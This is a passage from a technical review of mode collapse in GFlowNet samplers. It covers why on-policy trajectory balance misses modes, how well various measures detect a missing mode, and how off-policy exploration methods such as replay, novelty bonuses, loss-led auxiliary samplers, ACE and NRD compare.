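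Training with the reverse divergence can still recover missing modes in principle. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita prove that on-policy trajectory balance converges to the target from any starting point if every path has its own adjustable probability and each update uses the exact average over all paths. Real training, however, has a limited number of updates and estimates each one from a sample. In their Rings example, the sampler starts at the centre of a 31 by 31 grid, takes 30 steps and should end on one of two rings, with radii of 3 and 12. The outer ring holds about four-fifths of the reward. Standard trajectory balance was trained with a tenth of all steps chosen at random. After about 2.7 million paths on this grid of only 961 cells, it still had a total variation distance of 0.639 from the target, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

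### How early finds reinforce themselves

In Rings, the outer ring isn't especially hard to reach at first. An untrained policy that picks its moves uniformly ends at least 12 cells from the centre about once in 400 attempts, or two or three times per batch of 1,024. Reaching it gets harder during training as the sampler concentrates on what it has already found. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows a GFlowNet on the same target drawing far too many samples from one ring while neglecting the more distant one.

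*Boosted GFlowNets* explains this by splitting the average loss into an easy region A and a hard region B:

$$\text{average loss}=Q(A)\,L_A+Q(B)\,L_B,$$

where Q is the share of training paths that end in each region and L is the average loss there. Training fits the easy region first, so L_A falls towards zero. All of the remaining signal comes from the second term, which is small when Q(B) is small, however large L_B may be. If training is on-policy, learning the easy modes also makes the sampler visit them more, which lowers Q(B) further.

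Sampling noise adds to this early in training, while Z is still too low. Suppose the two-bit sampler starts with Z = 1 and gives each string a probability of 0.25. The string 01 should have a probability of 0.05, so it is five times too likely. But the forward side of its balance equation is 1 × 0.25, which is less than its reward of 1, so an update on that path makes 01 even more likely. Updates raise the probability of every path drawn, and since probabilities sum to one, paths missing from the batch become less likely. These errors cancel on average over many batches, as the proof above requires, but in any single batch they favour whatever the sampler happened to find.

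*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) isolates the problem in a chain of states, where the sampler can either stop at each state or advance to the next. The chain has 100 states in the paper's experiment. Stopping at either end earns a reward of 101, and stopping at any of the 98 states between them earns 1. The rewards total 300, so a correct sampler stops at the first state with probability 101/300, or about 0.337.

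An untrained policy that advances with probability 0.5 at each step reaches the far end with probability 0.5^N, which is about 10⁻³⁰ for this chain. If the policy never changed, the sampler would almost certainly never reach the far reward. With on-policy training, it found the reward after about 190,000 paths but still had not converged to the correct probabilities after 200,000.

Two opposite effects explain that figure. Suppose the sampler has learned the rewards of the start and the next k states, and gives no flow to anything further on. It then stops at the start with probability 101/(101 + k). For k = 5 that is 95%, far above both the initial 50% and the correct 34%, so learning the reward at the start has made the far end harder to reach. But each middle state also has a small reward, so learning it sends some paths further along the chain, and the untrained 50/50 choices there take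 a few of them slightly further still. The sampler eventually reaches the far end, but at any point in training only about one path in 100 to 200 ends at the last state it has learned about.

The middle rewards matter a great deal. Malek and colleagues trained on-policy samplers on HyperGrid environments where these rewards nearly vanish, with only 0.0001 per cell in the trough, and reported the final error in each cell's probability. These errors shrink as the grids grow, but the total error does not show the same improvement, assuming the reported errors are averages over cells and can be multiplied by the number of cells.

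| Grid | Reported error | Error times number of cells | Total error if all samples fall in one mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.00146 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.000366 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.0000916 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 0.0000286 | 1.87 | 1.875 |

A sampler that puts everything into one of four equal modes gives that mode 0.75 too much and each of the others 0.25 too little, for a total error of 1.5. These samplers' errors are close enough to 1.5 to suggest that they never left the first corner. The results also barely varied between runs, as expected if every run stopped at the same mode. Whitammer and colleagues' trajectory balance sampler found all four modes on a grid of the same size, 128 by 128, though with a trough reward ten times higher. Exploratory paths greatly sped up its convergence.

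### Why larger batches barely help

Younis and colleagues argue that drawing more paths per update does very little to help find missing modes. Their argument uses the reachable set, which contains all the objects that the current policy produces with probability at least ε within T steps. A neural network policy usually gives every permitted step some positive probability, so no object is impossible, but some may be too unlikely to appear in a realistic number of samples.

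Suppose reaching a mode takes six unlikely steps, each of which the current policy chooses one time in ten. The mode then turns up once in a million paths. A batch of 1,024 paths has a 0.1% chance of including it, and a batch eight times larger has a 0.8% chance. With either batch size, training needs a million paths on average to find the mode, and with twelve such steps it would need a trillion. The expected number of paths is 1/ε, where ε is the probability that a path reaches the mode, so it grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps. A larger batch raises the chance of finding the mode in each batch only in proportion to its size, and most of the extra paths lead to modes the sampler already reaches. Younis and colleagues cite a similar plateau in reinforcement learning, where on-policy training stops benefiting from additional parallel environments at some tens of thousands.

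The argument describes a single moment in training, but the reachable set changes with every update. On Malek and colleagues' chain, the sampler initially had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ of reaching the far end, which came within reach after 190,000 paths because each newly learned state extended the reachable set. For a fixed total number of paths, larger batches mean fewer updates and so fewer chances for the set to grow. On grids with a trough of near-zero reward, there is little reward to draw the sampler further out, whatever the batch size.

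### Three causes of undercoverage

In all of these examples, training samples too few paths to the missing mode. A mode can also remain undercovered after training has visited it, because of forgetting, poor credit assignment, or a network that is too small. These problems need different fixes.

**Modes never visited.** The chain shows this problem most clearly because Malek and colleagues used a table with a separate adjustable number for every state instead of a neural network. The table can represent the correct sampler exactly, and learning about one state doesn't overwrite what was learned about another, so only the choice of training paths can prevent it from learning the correct sampler.

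A GFlowNet sampler can lose a mode it has already found. Its neural network uses the same weights for many paths, so an update that corrects the current batch can also change the probabilities of paths outside it. If paths to a mode stop appearing in training, nothing corrects these changes. This can happen even with an exploratory behaviour policy, if it moves on to new regions and stops sampling paths to the old ones. Malek and colleagues include the main sampler's own paths in every batch, partly to retain modes it has already found.

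Training can also assign credit poorly. Trajectory balance computes a single log-ratio for a whole path and applies it to every step. If a 40-step path ends in an unexpectedly high reward because of its first step, the update also raises the probability of the other 39, and it takes many more paths to learn which step mattered. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen et al., 2023) describes a related problem for objects that can be built in several orders. Suppose a molecule scores well because it contains a certain fragment, but the sampled path added other pieces between the fragment's pieces. The fragment never appeared on its own as a partial object on that path, so training may give it too little flow, and the sampler is slower to find other molecules that contain it.

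Shen and colleagues also measured the result on biochemical design tasks small enough for a computer to list every object. The average reward of the samples rose very slowly towards the correct value, or never reached it, even after tens of thousands of training rounds. The samplers spread too much probability over the many low-reward objects and too little over the high-reward ones, rather than collapsing onto a few objects.

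*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that when language models are trained as GFlowNets, the variety of their first few words can drop sharply, so that texts that differ later on share almost identical openings. Adding a training signal on unfinished texts reduced the problem, which suggests that poor credit assignment for the early words was part of the cause.

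**The network may be too small for the target.** For example, a two-bit network that chooses the second bit without using the first cannot learn to repeat the first bit, so no amount of exploration will make it correct. The divergence that training minimises determines which wrong answer it reaches. The forward divergence is lowest when both bits are fair coin flips, which gives every string a probability of 25%. The reverse divergence is lowest when each bit is 0 with probability 0.75, or when each is 1 with probability 0.75.

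| String | Target | Best fit, forward divergence | Best fit, reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 45% | 25% | 56% |
| 01 | 5% | 25% | 19% |
| 10 | 5% | 25% | 19% |
| 11 | 45% | 25% | 6% |

On-policy trajectory balance follows the gradient of the reverse divergence, so this network ends up sampling one mode nine times as often as the other, although it keeps visiting both. Unlike the sampler that never starts with 1, it cannot bring its loss close to zero, and its average loss stays at about 0.68.

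Hu and colleagues call this remainder parameterization incompleteness. It is the part of the imbalance that no small change to the network's parameters would reduce. It has no effect on the gradient, so training can stop completely while it is still large. They prove that it is zero for a table like the one in the chain experiment. For other networks, their bound on the sampling error adds a term for the size of the gradient to a term for incompleteness, and poor coverage magnifies the incompleteness term.

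In larger experiments the causes overlap, but we can sometimes put an upper limit on how much of the error comes from the network's size. On Rings, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita found that standard training left a network at a distance of 0.639 from the target. They also trained a network of the same size with a modified update that strengthens paths whose probability is too low, and it reached 0.110. The network's size therefore accounts for at most 0.110 of the 0.639.

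## How can missing modes be detected?

Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita could measure the exact error on Rings only because the grid is so small. Most targets are far too large for that, and the training loss can be low even when the sampler misses a mode. Researchers have a range of measures that need less computation, but a sampler that has lost half of its target distribution can get a perfect score on several of them.

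### Exact distances and mode counts

When a computer can list every object, the usual measure is the total variation distance between the sampler's probabilities P(x) and the correct ones:

$$TV=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x\left|P(x)-\frac{R(x)}{Z}\right|.$$

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move for the sampler's distribution to match the target. For the collapsed two-bit sampler, which starts with 1 only once in a million attempts, it is 0.5. Any missing mode increases this distance, but it can be used only on small problems, and a method that does well on those may fail on larger ones. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared a dozen samplers for continuous variables on mixtures of separate peaks. In two dimensions, every method except the simplest (a single Gaussian) produced samples from all the peaks. In 50 dimensions, only the diffusion-based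 methods did.

If an experimenter knows where the modes are, as on HyperGrid, counting the ones that appear among the samples takes less computation. Many GFlowNet papers instead count the high-reward objects found at any point in training. That count can never fall, so a sampler of two-bit strings that found the string 11 early in training and later stopped producing it would still get credit for it. If nobody knows how many modes exist, a count of 1,500 could be nearly all of them or a tiny fraction.

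### Why the weights of the modes matter

Counts also don't measure how much probability each mode receives, and modes of equal height can hold different amounts. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (Baruah, 2025) gives an example from particle physics. A measured asymmetry in the decay of B mesons fits two values of an angle equally well, so the posterior has two modes of the same height. However, the prior is uniform in a different parameter, and the range of that parameter that fits the data is six times wider around one solution than around the other. The edge of the prior cuts off part of the wider mode, which leaves it with 81% of the probability and the narrower one with 19%.

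A sampler that split its samples 50/50 between the two modes of Baruah's posterior would find both but get their weights badly wrong. It would still score higher than a correct sampler on entropic mode coverage, which Blessing and colleagues propose for targets with known modes of equal weight. This score is 0 if all samples fall in one mode and 1 if they spread evenly over all modes, so the 50/50 split would score 1 and the correct split about 0.70. Blessing and colleagues also describe a version for unequal modes, but it requires knowing their correct relative weights.

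Baruah trained normalizing flows, networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one, and they came close to the correct split. Five networks that started from a single Gaussian gave the larger mode 82.4% on average, while the exact figure is 81.1%. Their results differed by only about 0.1 percentage points, less than a tenth of their shared error. All five had learned from the same weighted sample, so they could all have inherited the same bias. The spread between runs greatly understated the error, which only the exact calculation revealed.

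### Measures that use the sampler's own output

Most of the other measures start from the importance weight of an object, w(x) = R(x)/P(x). A perfect sampler has P(x) = R(x)/Z, so every weight equals Z. The effective sample size measures how equal the weights are:

$$ESS=\frac{(\text{mean of }w)^2}{\text{mean of }w^2}.$$

The effective sample size is 100% when all weights are equal and falls towards zero when a few objects have much larger weights than the rest. In the collapsed two-bit sampler, 00 has weight 9/0.9 = 10 and 01 has weight 1/0.1 = 10. The sampler produces almost no other strings, so its effective sample size is 100%.

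A string that starts with 1 has a weight of ten million. If one turned up among 1,000 samples, the effective sample size would drop to 0.1%. But the chance of that is only 0.1%, and otherwise the experimenter sees a perfect effective sample size. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) gives the same warning about normalizing flows and adds that mode collapse is hardest to detect on targets where MCMC also fails, which most need a better sampler.

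The average of log w over the sampler's output is a lower bound on log Z, often called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It falls short of log Z by exactly the reverse divergence. For the collapsed sampler, the bound is log 10 (2.30) and log Z is log 20 (3.00), so the shortfall is log 2, or 0.69 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Nobody can notice this shortfall without knowing Z. A second training run with a higher bound would show that the first had missed something, but if the second run had lost the other half of the target, its bound would also be 2.30.

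Another popular check is to compare the mean reward of the samples with the correct mean, which is the sum of R(x)²/Z over all objects. A shortfall indicates that the sampler doesn't match the target. When Shen and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to design DNA sequences that bind to a yeast protein, trajectory balance levelled off at 78% of the correct mean. But they acknowledge that a sampler can match the mean and still give every object the wrong probability. The collapsed sampler does this on the two-bit target. The correct mean is (81 + 1 + 1 + 81)/20 = 8.2, and the sampler's mean is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1, which is also 8.2. Shen and colleagues also used the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the whole distribution of sampled rewards with the correct one. It wouldn't detect this failure either, because the collapsed sampler and a perfect one both return a reward of 9 in 90% of cases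 and a reward of 1 in the rest.

| Measure | Objects needed | Perfect sampler | Collapsed sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Sampler's own | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Effective sample size | Sampler's own | 100% | 100% |
| Lower bound on log Z | Sampler's own | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| Upper bound on log Z | Samples from the target | 3.00 | 9.21 |
| Effective sample size | Samples from the target | 100% | 0.0004% |
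| Total variation distance | Every object | 0 | 0.5 |

### Measures that use samples from the target

Averaging log w over samples from the target, rather than from the sampler, gives an upper bound on log Z. This bound exceeds log Z by the forward divergence, which is about 6.2 nats for the collapsed sampler, so the upper bound is 9.21. An experimenter with both bounds can tell from the 6.9-nat gap between them that something is wrong, even without knowing Z.

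*Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison on a physical model whose distribution has two mirror-image modes. Z can be estimated from the sampler's output, as the average weight w, or from target samples, as 1 divided by the average of 1/w. The first estimate divided by the second gives a score, which is the share of the target that the sampler covers. The two-bit sampler would score 10/20 = 0.5. On a 16 by 8 lattice, a flow trained on its own samples dropped one of the two modes and correctly scored about 0.5. On a 64 by 8 lattice, flows with the mirror symmetry built into the network fitted so poorly that the score fell towards zero. *Machine Learning of Thermodynamic Observables in the Presence of Mode Collapse* (2021) also recommends the estimate from target samples as a consistency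 check whenever a sampler might have dropped a mode.

Samples from the target are hard to get. Nicoli and colleagues point out that anyone who has them can usually measure the quantities of interest directly and doesn't need to train a sampler. Blessing and colleagues used twelve targets, but the seven they class as real-world problems came without samples or a known Z, so they could report only the lower bound for those seven.

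A Markov chain can supply approximate samples, but on a rugged target it may be stuck in the same mode as the sampler. If a chain produced only two-bit strings that start with 0, every weight would again be 10. The upper and lower bounds would both equal 2.30, and the estimated covered share would be 1. Agreement between the two kinds of estimate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the chain has visited every mode.

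The upper bound can also mislead when it compares different kinds of sampler. If an object can be built by several routes, P(x) is a sum over all of them, which takes a lot of computation. Experimenters often use the weight of a whole path instead, which makes both bounds looser. Blessing and colleagues compared samplers on a target built from small images of clothing, where the correct log Z is 0. A single Gaussian produced only one type of clothing and scored 0 for mode coverage, while a diffusion sampler scored 0.62. Yet the Gaussian's upper bound was 939, closer to 0 than the diffusion sampler's 3,925, so the collapsed method looked better. Blessing and colleagues attribute such reversals to the looseness that paths add. The same problem affects GFlowNets that can build an object in many orders, but not those that write strings from left to right.

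### Checks on chosen objects

Without the exact target distribution for comparison, detecting a missing mode requires objects from that mode. They don't have to be sampled in the correct proportions, because one can compute the sampler's probability for any object, whatever its source. For example, a theory written by a person could reveal a missing mode even if the sampler would never have generated that theory.

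Many GFlowNet papers report the rank correlation between the rewards of a set of test objects and the sampler's log-probabilities for them. This can reveal a missing mode if the test set includes objects from that mode. But Shen and colleagues note that a wrong sampler can have a perfect correlation, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the objects. For example, suppose the target distribution gives the two-bit strings 00 and 11 a probability of 45% each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 5% each. A sampler that gave the first pair 26% each and the second pair 24% each would still score 1.0.

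da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, propose a stricter check called flow consistency in subgraphs, or FCS. It takes a small random set of objects and rescales the sampler's probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the set. It does the same with the rewards, computes the total variation distance between the two, and averages the result over many sets. Since the rewards are rescaled too, Z is not needed. If every set of the chosen size has some chance of selection, FCS is zero only when the sampler is exactly right.

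Suppose we check the collapsed sampler using sets of two. For the pair 00 and 01, the rescaled probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which match the rewards, so the distance is 0. For 00 and 11, they are almost exactly 1 and 0, but matching the rewards would require 0.5 each, so the distance is 0.5. Averaged over all six possible pairs, FCS is 0.33, which clearly indicates a problem. But if the pairs came from the sampler's own output, nearly all of them would be 00 and 01, and FCS would be close to 0.

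The method therefore depends on where the sets come from. Da Silva and colleagues sample batches of paths from a fixed policy and use the finished objects. For their set-building task, they drew 32 batches of up to 128 objects, at most 4,096 in all. If the policy reaches a mode once in a million paths, the check has about a 0.4% chance of including that mode. A policy that reached it much more often would let the check detect that the mode is missing, but that policy could also have supplied the paths for training.

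On the tasks where da Silva and colleagues could compute both FCS and the exact total variation distance, the rank correlation between the two was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and FCS took up to 1,000 times less computation. But neither task had separated modes. The log-reward in both was a sum of contributions from the individual parts, so one can reach the best object by improving one part at a time. The high correlations show that FCS can measure errors spread across the whole distribution, but they give little evidence about whether it would detect a lost mode.

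The paper also proves that, with high confidence, the true distance is at most the measured FCS plus two correction terms. The first accounts for sampling noise, and at 95% confidence with 32 batches it is already 0.43, while the distance itself can be at most 1. The second is the sampler's error on the worst possible batch, multiplied by the number of objects and divided by twice the batch size. For 10^14 objects and batches of 128, that error is multiplied by about 400 billion. The guarantee is then uninformative unless the error on the worst batch is already known to be tiny, and the error would be large on a batch from a missing mode.

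FCS caught errors that the usual measures missed. da Silva and colleagues tested versions of two GFlowNet methods that omit a constraint tying the flow at each finished object to its reward. They proved that without this constraint, a sampler can reach zero loss and still have the wrong distribution. On the set and multiset tasks, these versions found more high-reward objects than trajectory balance, and their best 100 objects had a higher average reward. They also scored 100% on a common accuracy measure, which divides the mean reward by the correct mean and caps the result at 100%. Trajectory balance scored 94% and 81%, although it came much closer to the target distribution. Only FCS ranked the samplers correctly. One method's lead author confirmed that the original code for the set task had omitted the constraint, so the error had affected published results.

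Researchers now use FCS on problems where nobody can compute the exact distance. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) reports that giving the sampler a memory of its construction path lowers FCS from 0.091 to 0.053 on a space of about 10^14 sets. This is good evidence of a better fit on the sets checked, but it can't rule out a mode that both samplers and the check missed.

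Another option is to mix broad samples into the sampler's output. Baruah drew 90% of the samples from a trained flow and 10% from the prior, then weighted each sample by its importance weight under the mixture. The corrected share of the larger mode was 81.0%, which matches the exact 81.1% within statistical error. The same method would reveal the collapse of the two-bit sampler. If 10% of its strings were uniformly random, one in twenty of all strings would start with 1, the effective sample size would fall from 100% to about 12%, and the average weight would rise to the correct Z of 20.

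Broad sampling can reveal a missing mode when it has a reasonable chance of landing there. In a 100-bit version of the two-peak target, a typical string from the all-ones mode has about 90 ones, but 20,000 uniformly random strings have less than a 1% chance of including even one with 75 or more.

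## How far does off-policy exploration repair the problem?

An object from a mode that a GFlowNet has missed shows that the mode is missing, and the GFlowNet can also train on it. The object may come from the sampler itself, a Markov chain or a chemist. Training needs no importance weights to correct for the source, because a correct sampler has zero loss on every path.

The collapsed two-bit sampler shows how much this freedom helps. It starts a string with 1 once in a million attempts, but should do so half the time. The table gives the number of updates needed to raise that chance to one in ten, with a step size of 0.01, no sampling noise and Z held at 10.

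| Source of training paths | Paths that start with 1, at first | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler itself | 0.0001% | about 4 million |
| The sampler, with a tenth of its steps random | 5% | about 1,500 |
| Uniformly random strings | 50% | about 190 |

Importance weights would cancel this gain. They restore the average over the sampler's own paths, so they would shrink the contribution of each path that starts with 1 by a factor of 500,000, and the average update would be as small as in the first row.

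The loss doesn't indicate where to find useful paths, though. In the 40-bit version of the target where a single string holds half of the total reward, that string (the "needle") has a reward of 2^40 and every other string has a reward of 1. A sampler that produces every string equally often and has learned Z = 2^40 has zero loss on all the other strings and a loss of about 769 on the needle. A batch of a million random paths has only about a one-in-a-million chance of including the needle. No method can do much better, so failing on this target is not a defect. But some exploration methods also fail on much easier targets, and which targets they fail on depends on the signal they follow.

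### Random steps and flattened targets

The simplest method replaces a few of the sampler's steps with random ones, which aren't directed toward missing modes. This was enough for the two-bit target because a single random bit reaches the missing mode. If reaching a mode requires twenty bit values that the sampler has learned to avoid, and a tenth of all steps are random, each value comes up about 5% of the time and all twenty come up together about once in 10^26 paths. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues make the general point that once the sampler has nearly collapsed, neither its own choices nor the random ones have a realistic chance of reaching a distant mode.

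Random steps can also keep the sampler from reaching distant modes. On a 128 by 128 HyperGrid, reaching the far corner takes at least 192 moves, and a random action has a one-in-three chance of ending the trajectory. Even a policy that headed straight for that corner would arrive only about once in 670 attempts if a tenth of its steps were random. Malek and colleagues found that neither random steps nor tempering, which flattens the policy's probabilities, solved the problem on the chain of 100 states with a large reward at each end.

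Training can also start on a flatter target, with the rewards raised to a power b below 1 to make the troughs shallower. The power b then rises to 1. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, do this on the Ising model, a lattice of spins that each point up or down, with a higher reward when more neighbouring spins agree. At low temperatures their 16 by 16 lattice has two modes, one with nearly all spins up and one with nearly all spins down. Training begins at a higher temperature, where the modes are less separate, and reaches the final temperature after 40,000 of the 50,000 training rounds.

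Flattening works if the modes grow gradually out of a region that the sampler already covers, but the needle doesn't grow this way. With b at one half, the needle's share of the flattened target is still only about one in a million, and the sampler can't learn even that share unless it has already drawn the needle.

### Replaying earlier finds

A replay buffer stores objects found earlier in training and reuses them for later updates, usually favouring those with high rewards. It addresses forgetting, because a mode in the buffer keeps supplying training paths after the sampler has stopped producing it. It also allows many updates on an object that the sampler rarely finds.

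Zykova-Myzina and colleagues quote Ising model results by Carter, Choi and colleagues (2026) for discrete diffusion samplers, which are related to GFlowNets and can also be trained with trajectory balance. The magnetisation error in the table is close to 1 if nearly all the samples point the same way and 0 if the two directions balance.

| Training of the diffusion sampler | Lower bound on log Z | Upper bound on log Z | Magnetisation error |
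|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 309.79 | 377.92 | 0.97 |
| With a replay buffer | 310.42 | 310.56 | 0.04 |
| With a replay buffer and MCMC | 310.43 | 310.55 | 0.02 |

The true log Z must lie close to 310.5, and the on-policy sampler's lower bound is about 0.7 below it. Losing one of two equal modes would lower the bound by log 2, which matches this gap, so the sampler has almost certainly lost half of its target. The buffer fixed this, but it was less reliable with another loss, log-variance, which estimates Z from each batch. With that loss, the magnetisation error averaged 0.40, with a spread of 0.30.

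A buffer can preserve only the samples added to it. An untrained sampler is equally likely to choose up or down, so both Ising modes probably entered the buffer early. On the chain, on-policy training first reached the far end after about 190,000 paths, and a buffer could have sped up training only after that point.

### Novelty and disagreement

Other methods reward the sampler for reaching unfamiliar states. Generative augmented flow networks, which Pan, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, add a bonus for novelty. The usual way to measure novelty is random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the outputs of another, with fixed random weights, on the states visited so far. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar states and shrinks as the sampler revisits them, so it can serve as the bonus.

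Adding a novelty bonus to the reward changes the distribution the sampler learns while the bonus lasts. Sibling-augmented GFlowNets (Madan, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) therefore give the bonus to a second GFlowNet, the sibling, whose reward combines the original reward with the novelty summed along the path. The main sampler trains on both its own paths and the sibling's, but always with the original reward. This is possible because its loss accepts paths from any source.

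Novelty is a poor guide when most of the space is unvisited and has low reward. On the needle target, a billion evaluations would cover less than 0.1% of the strings, and all the rest would be equally worth visiting. The bonus can also disappear too soon. If the second network learns to predict the outputs for a whole region from a few visits, it will also predict them well for an isolated peak in that region, so the peak will earn little bonus even if it has never been scored.

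Thompson sampling, which Rector-Brooks, Madan and colleagues adapted to GFlowNets in 2023, uses disagreement between policies instead. It maintains several versions of the policy and picks one at random to generate each path. Using the same version for the whole path helps the sampler reach distant modes, because a policy that happens to favour moving right will keep moving right for 100 steps, while independent random steps will mostly cancel out or end the path early. However, the versions learn from much the same data. If all of them treat a region as empty, they will all avoid it, even if it contains a peak.

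### Looking where the loss is high

The loss itself can guide a second GFlowNet towards paths that the main sampler gets wrong. In *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) call the second network a teacher. With the settings that Malek and colleagues used to test the method, the teacher's reward for an object x is roughly

$$R_{\text{teacher}}(x)=\sqrt{R(x)}\times w\,\delta^2,$$

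where δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the balance equation. The factor w is 20 if the main sampler gives the path too little probability and 1 if it gives it too much. Malek and colleagues use a simpler rule, which adds the loss to the original reward:

$$R_{\text{aux}}=R+\lambda\,\delta^2.$$

With λ = 1, this rule works well on the collapsed two-bit sampler. The strings 00 and 01 have almost no loss and keep their rewards of 9 and 1. The strings 11 and 10 each have a loss of about 191, so their rewards rise to 200 and 192. An auxiliary sampler that learned these rewards would pick 1 as its first bit about 97.5% of the time. It finds 11 and 10 easily because it begins untrained and picks 0 or 1 as its first bit with equal probability.

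Malek and colleagues tested the method on HyperGrid with a trough reward of only 0.0001, using three seeds. The table gives the total error over all cells, again assuming that they report averages per cell. This error ranges from 0 for a perfect sampler to 2 for the worst possible one.

| Grid | On-policy | Novelty-led sibling | Loss-led auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
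| 128 × 128 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 | 1.71 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 1.87 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Both auxiliary methods found every mode, while on-policy training got stuck on every grid except the smallest. This is the best evidence that a second sampler can repair mode collapse, since the error is measured over the whole distribution. The choice between novelty and loss made little difference. The more complicated teacher rule didn't help much either. On the 128 by 128 grid, its average error was slightly higher than the simple rule's, but the difference was well within the spread between seeds. Malek and colleagues found that the auxiliary sampler became unnecessary once the main one had found all the modes.

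Loss-led exploration clearly outperformed novelty-led exploration on another task, in which the sampler writes strings of 0s and 1s that stand for opening and closing brackets. Only complete strings with balanced brackets earn a substantial reward, and about 6.6 billion strings of length 40 qualify. At that length, the probability each sampler gave to these strings was off by 0.99 for on-policy training, 0.98 for the novelty-led method and 0.02 for the loss-led one. Malek and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a network which has learned part of the bracket rule has a low loss on many strings it has never seen. The loss-led auxiliary can skip those strings, while a novelty bonus still rewards visits to them. However, the measure doesn't show how evenly the sampler covers the valid strings. At length 24, on-policy training also did as well as the loss-led method.

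No method did well on a third task, inferring causal graphs from synthetic data. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing about which links exist and 1 for perfect prediction. With 13 variables, on-policy training scored 0.56, the novelty-led method 0.55 and the loss-led method 0.57. Better exploration may have helped little because many graphs can fit data from a few variables.

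An auxiliary sampler can calculate the loss only on paths that it draws. In a HyperGrid, for example, the far mode might be a single cell with no plateau around it. Once the main sampler has learned that the trough has a constant low reward, its loss is near zero on every cell next to the peak, so the loss does not direct the auxiliary sampler there. Conversely, if the network is too small to fit the rewards in some region, the loss there never falls, and the auxiliary sampler may keep returning even though the main sampler has nothing more to learn from that region.

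### Avoiding what the sampler already covers

Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), the method in *Avoid What You Know*, sorts objects into those that the main sampler covers and those that it neglects. In several of the experiments, an object counts as covered if Z times its probability is at least a fifth of its reward. The explorer, a second GFlowNet, should sample only the neglected objects, in proportion to their rewards. For the collapsed two-bit sampler, these are the objects 11 and 10. Their total reward is 10, the same as the main sampler's learned Z, so the explorer's paths get half of the weight in training. As the main sampler improves, the neglected set shrinks and the explorer's paths lose weight.

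Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues prove that if both samplers have collapsed onto the same region, the average update pushes the explorer out of it. But this push can be very weak, because it is proportional to how much the explorer's chance of leaving changes with its parameters. If the explorer also starts with 1 only once in a million attempts, the push on its log-odds is about 0.0000007, compared with 0.000028 from ordinary on-policy training. In practice, the explorer has to find the neglected region before it collapses, and it has a fair chance of doing so because it starts untrained and takes some random steps.

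A second network may not be necessary. Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita cut the error on Rings from 0.639 to 0.110 with a modified update called Negative Reinforce Dynamics (NRD). It adds a term that raises the probability of each sampled path by an amount proportional to its squared error, but only if the path has too little probability. Without this restriction, the term would also raise the probability of paths that already have too much, and training could settle on a wrong distribution.

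On the two-bit target, sampling a path to 11 would normally raise the log-odds of starting with 1 by about 28 units. NRD adds another 191, but only when such a path is sampled. Raising that probability from one in a million to one in ten would then take about half a million updates instead of four million, which is still thousands of times slower than training on uniformly random strings.

Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita also compared seven methods on designing peptides of up to ten amino acids. They counted the distinct peptides that a set of classifiers rated at least 95% likely to kill or inhibit some microbe. Each method had 3,000 policy updates and four seeds, and the figures are geometric means.

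| Method | What guides it | Qualifying peptides |
|---|---|---|
| NRD | Extra weight on underweighted paths | 11,637 |
| ACE | Neglected objects | 2,674 |
| Linex | A different loss, no added explorer | 953 |
| Adaptive teacher | High loss | 218 |
| Trajectory balance | No added signal | 111 |
| Contrastive balance | A loss that compares pairs of paths | 107 |
| Sibling-augmented | Novelty | 81 |

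These counts measure discovery, not whether each kind of peptide got its correct share of samples. The budget also included updates to the second network, which left the main sampler with only 1,500 updates under ACE, the teacher and the sibling. That could explain why the novelty-led method came last here after finding every mode on HyperGrid. The ranking also varied across seeds and tasks. ACE beat NRD in one of the four seeds, and either ACE or the adaptive teacher found better objects on some other sequence tasks. Other experiments measured distance from the target on Rings, two other two-dimensional targets and a 15 by 15 HyperGrid. NRD had the lowest average error on all four, although the sibling's results overlapped with NRD's on one of them.

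The strong results of NRD and Linex suggest that part of the problem is how training responds when the sampler finds a mode. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) also reports that α-GFNs, an adjustable family of GFlowNets, discover more modes on sets, bit sequences and molecules.

### Searching during training

One can search directly for high-reward objects and train the sampler on the results, rather than wait for a policy to produce better paths. A slow search is acceptable because it runs only during training, and the finished network still draws each sample with little compute.

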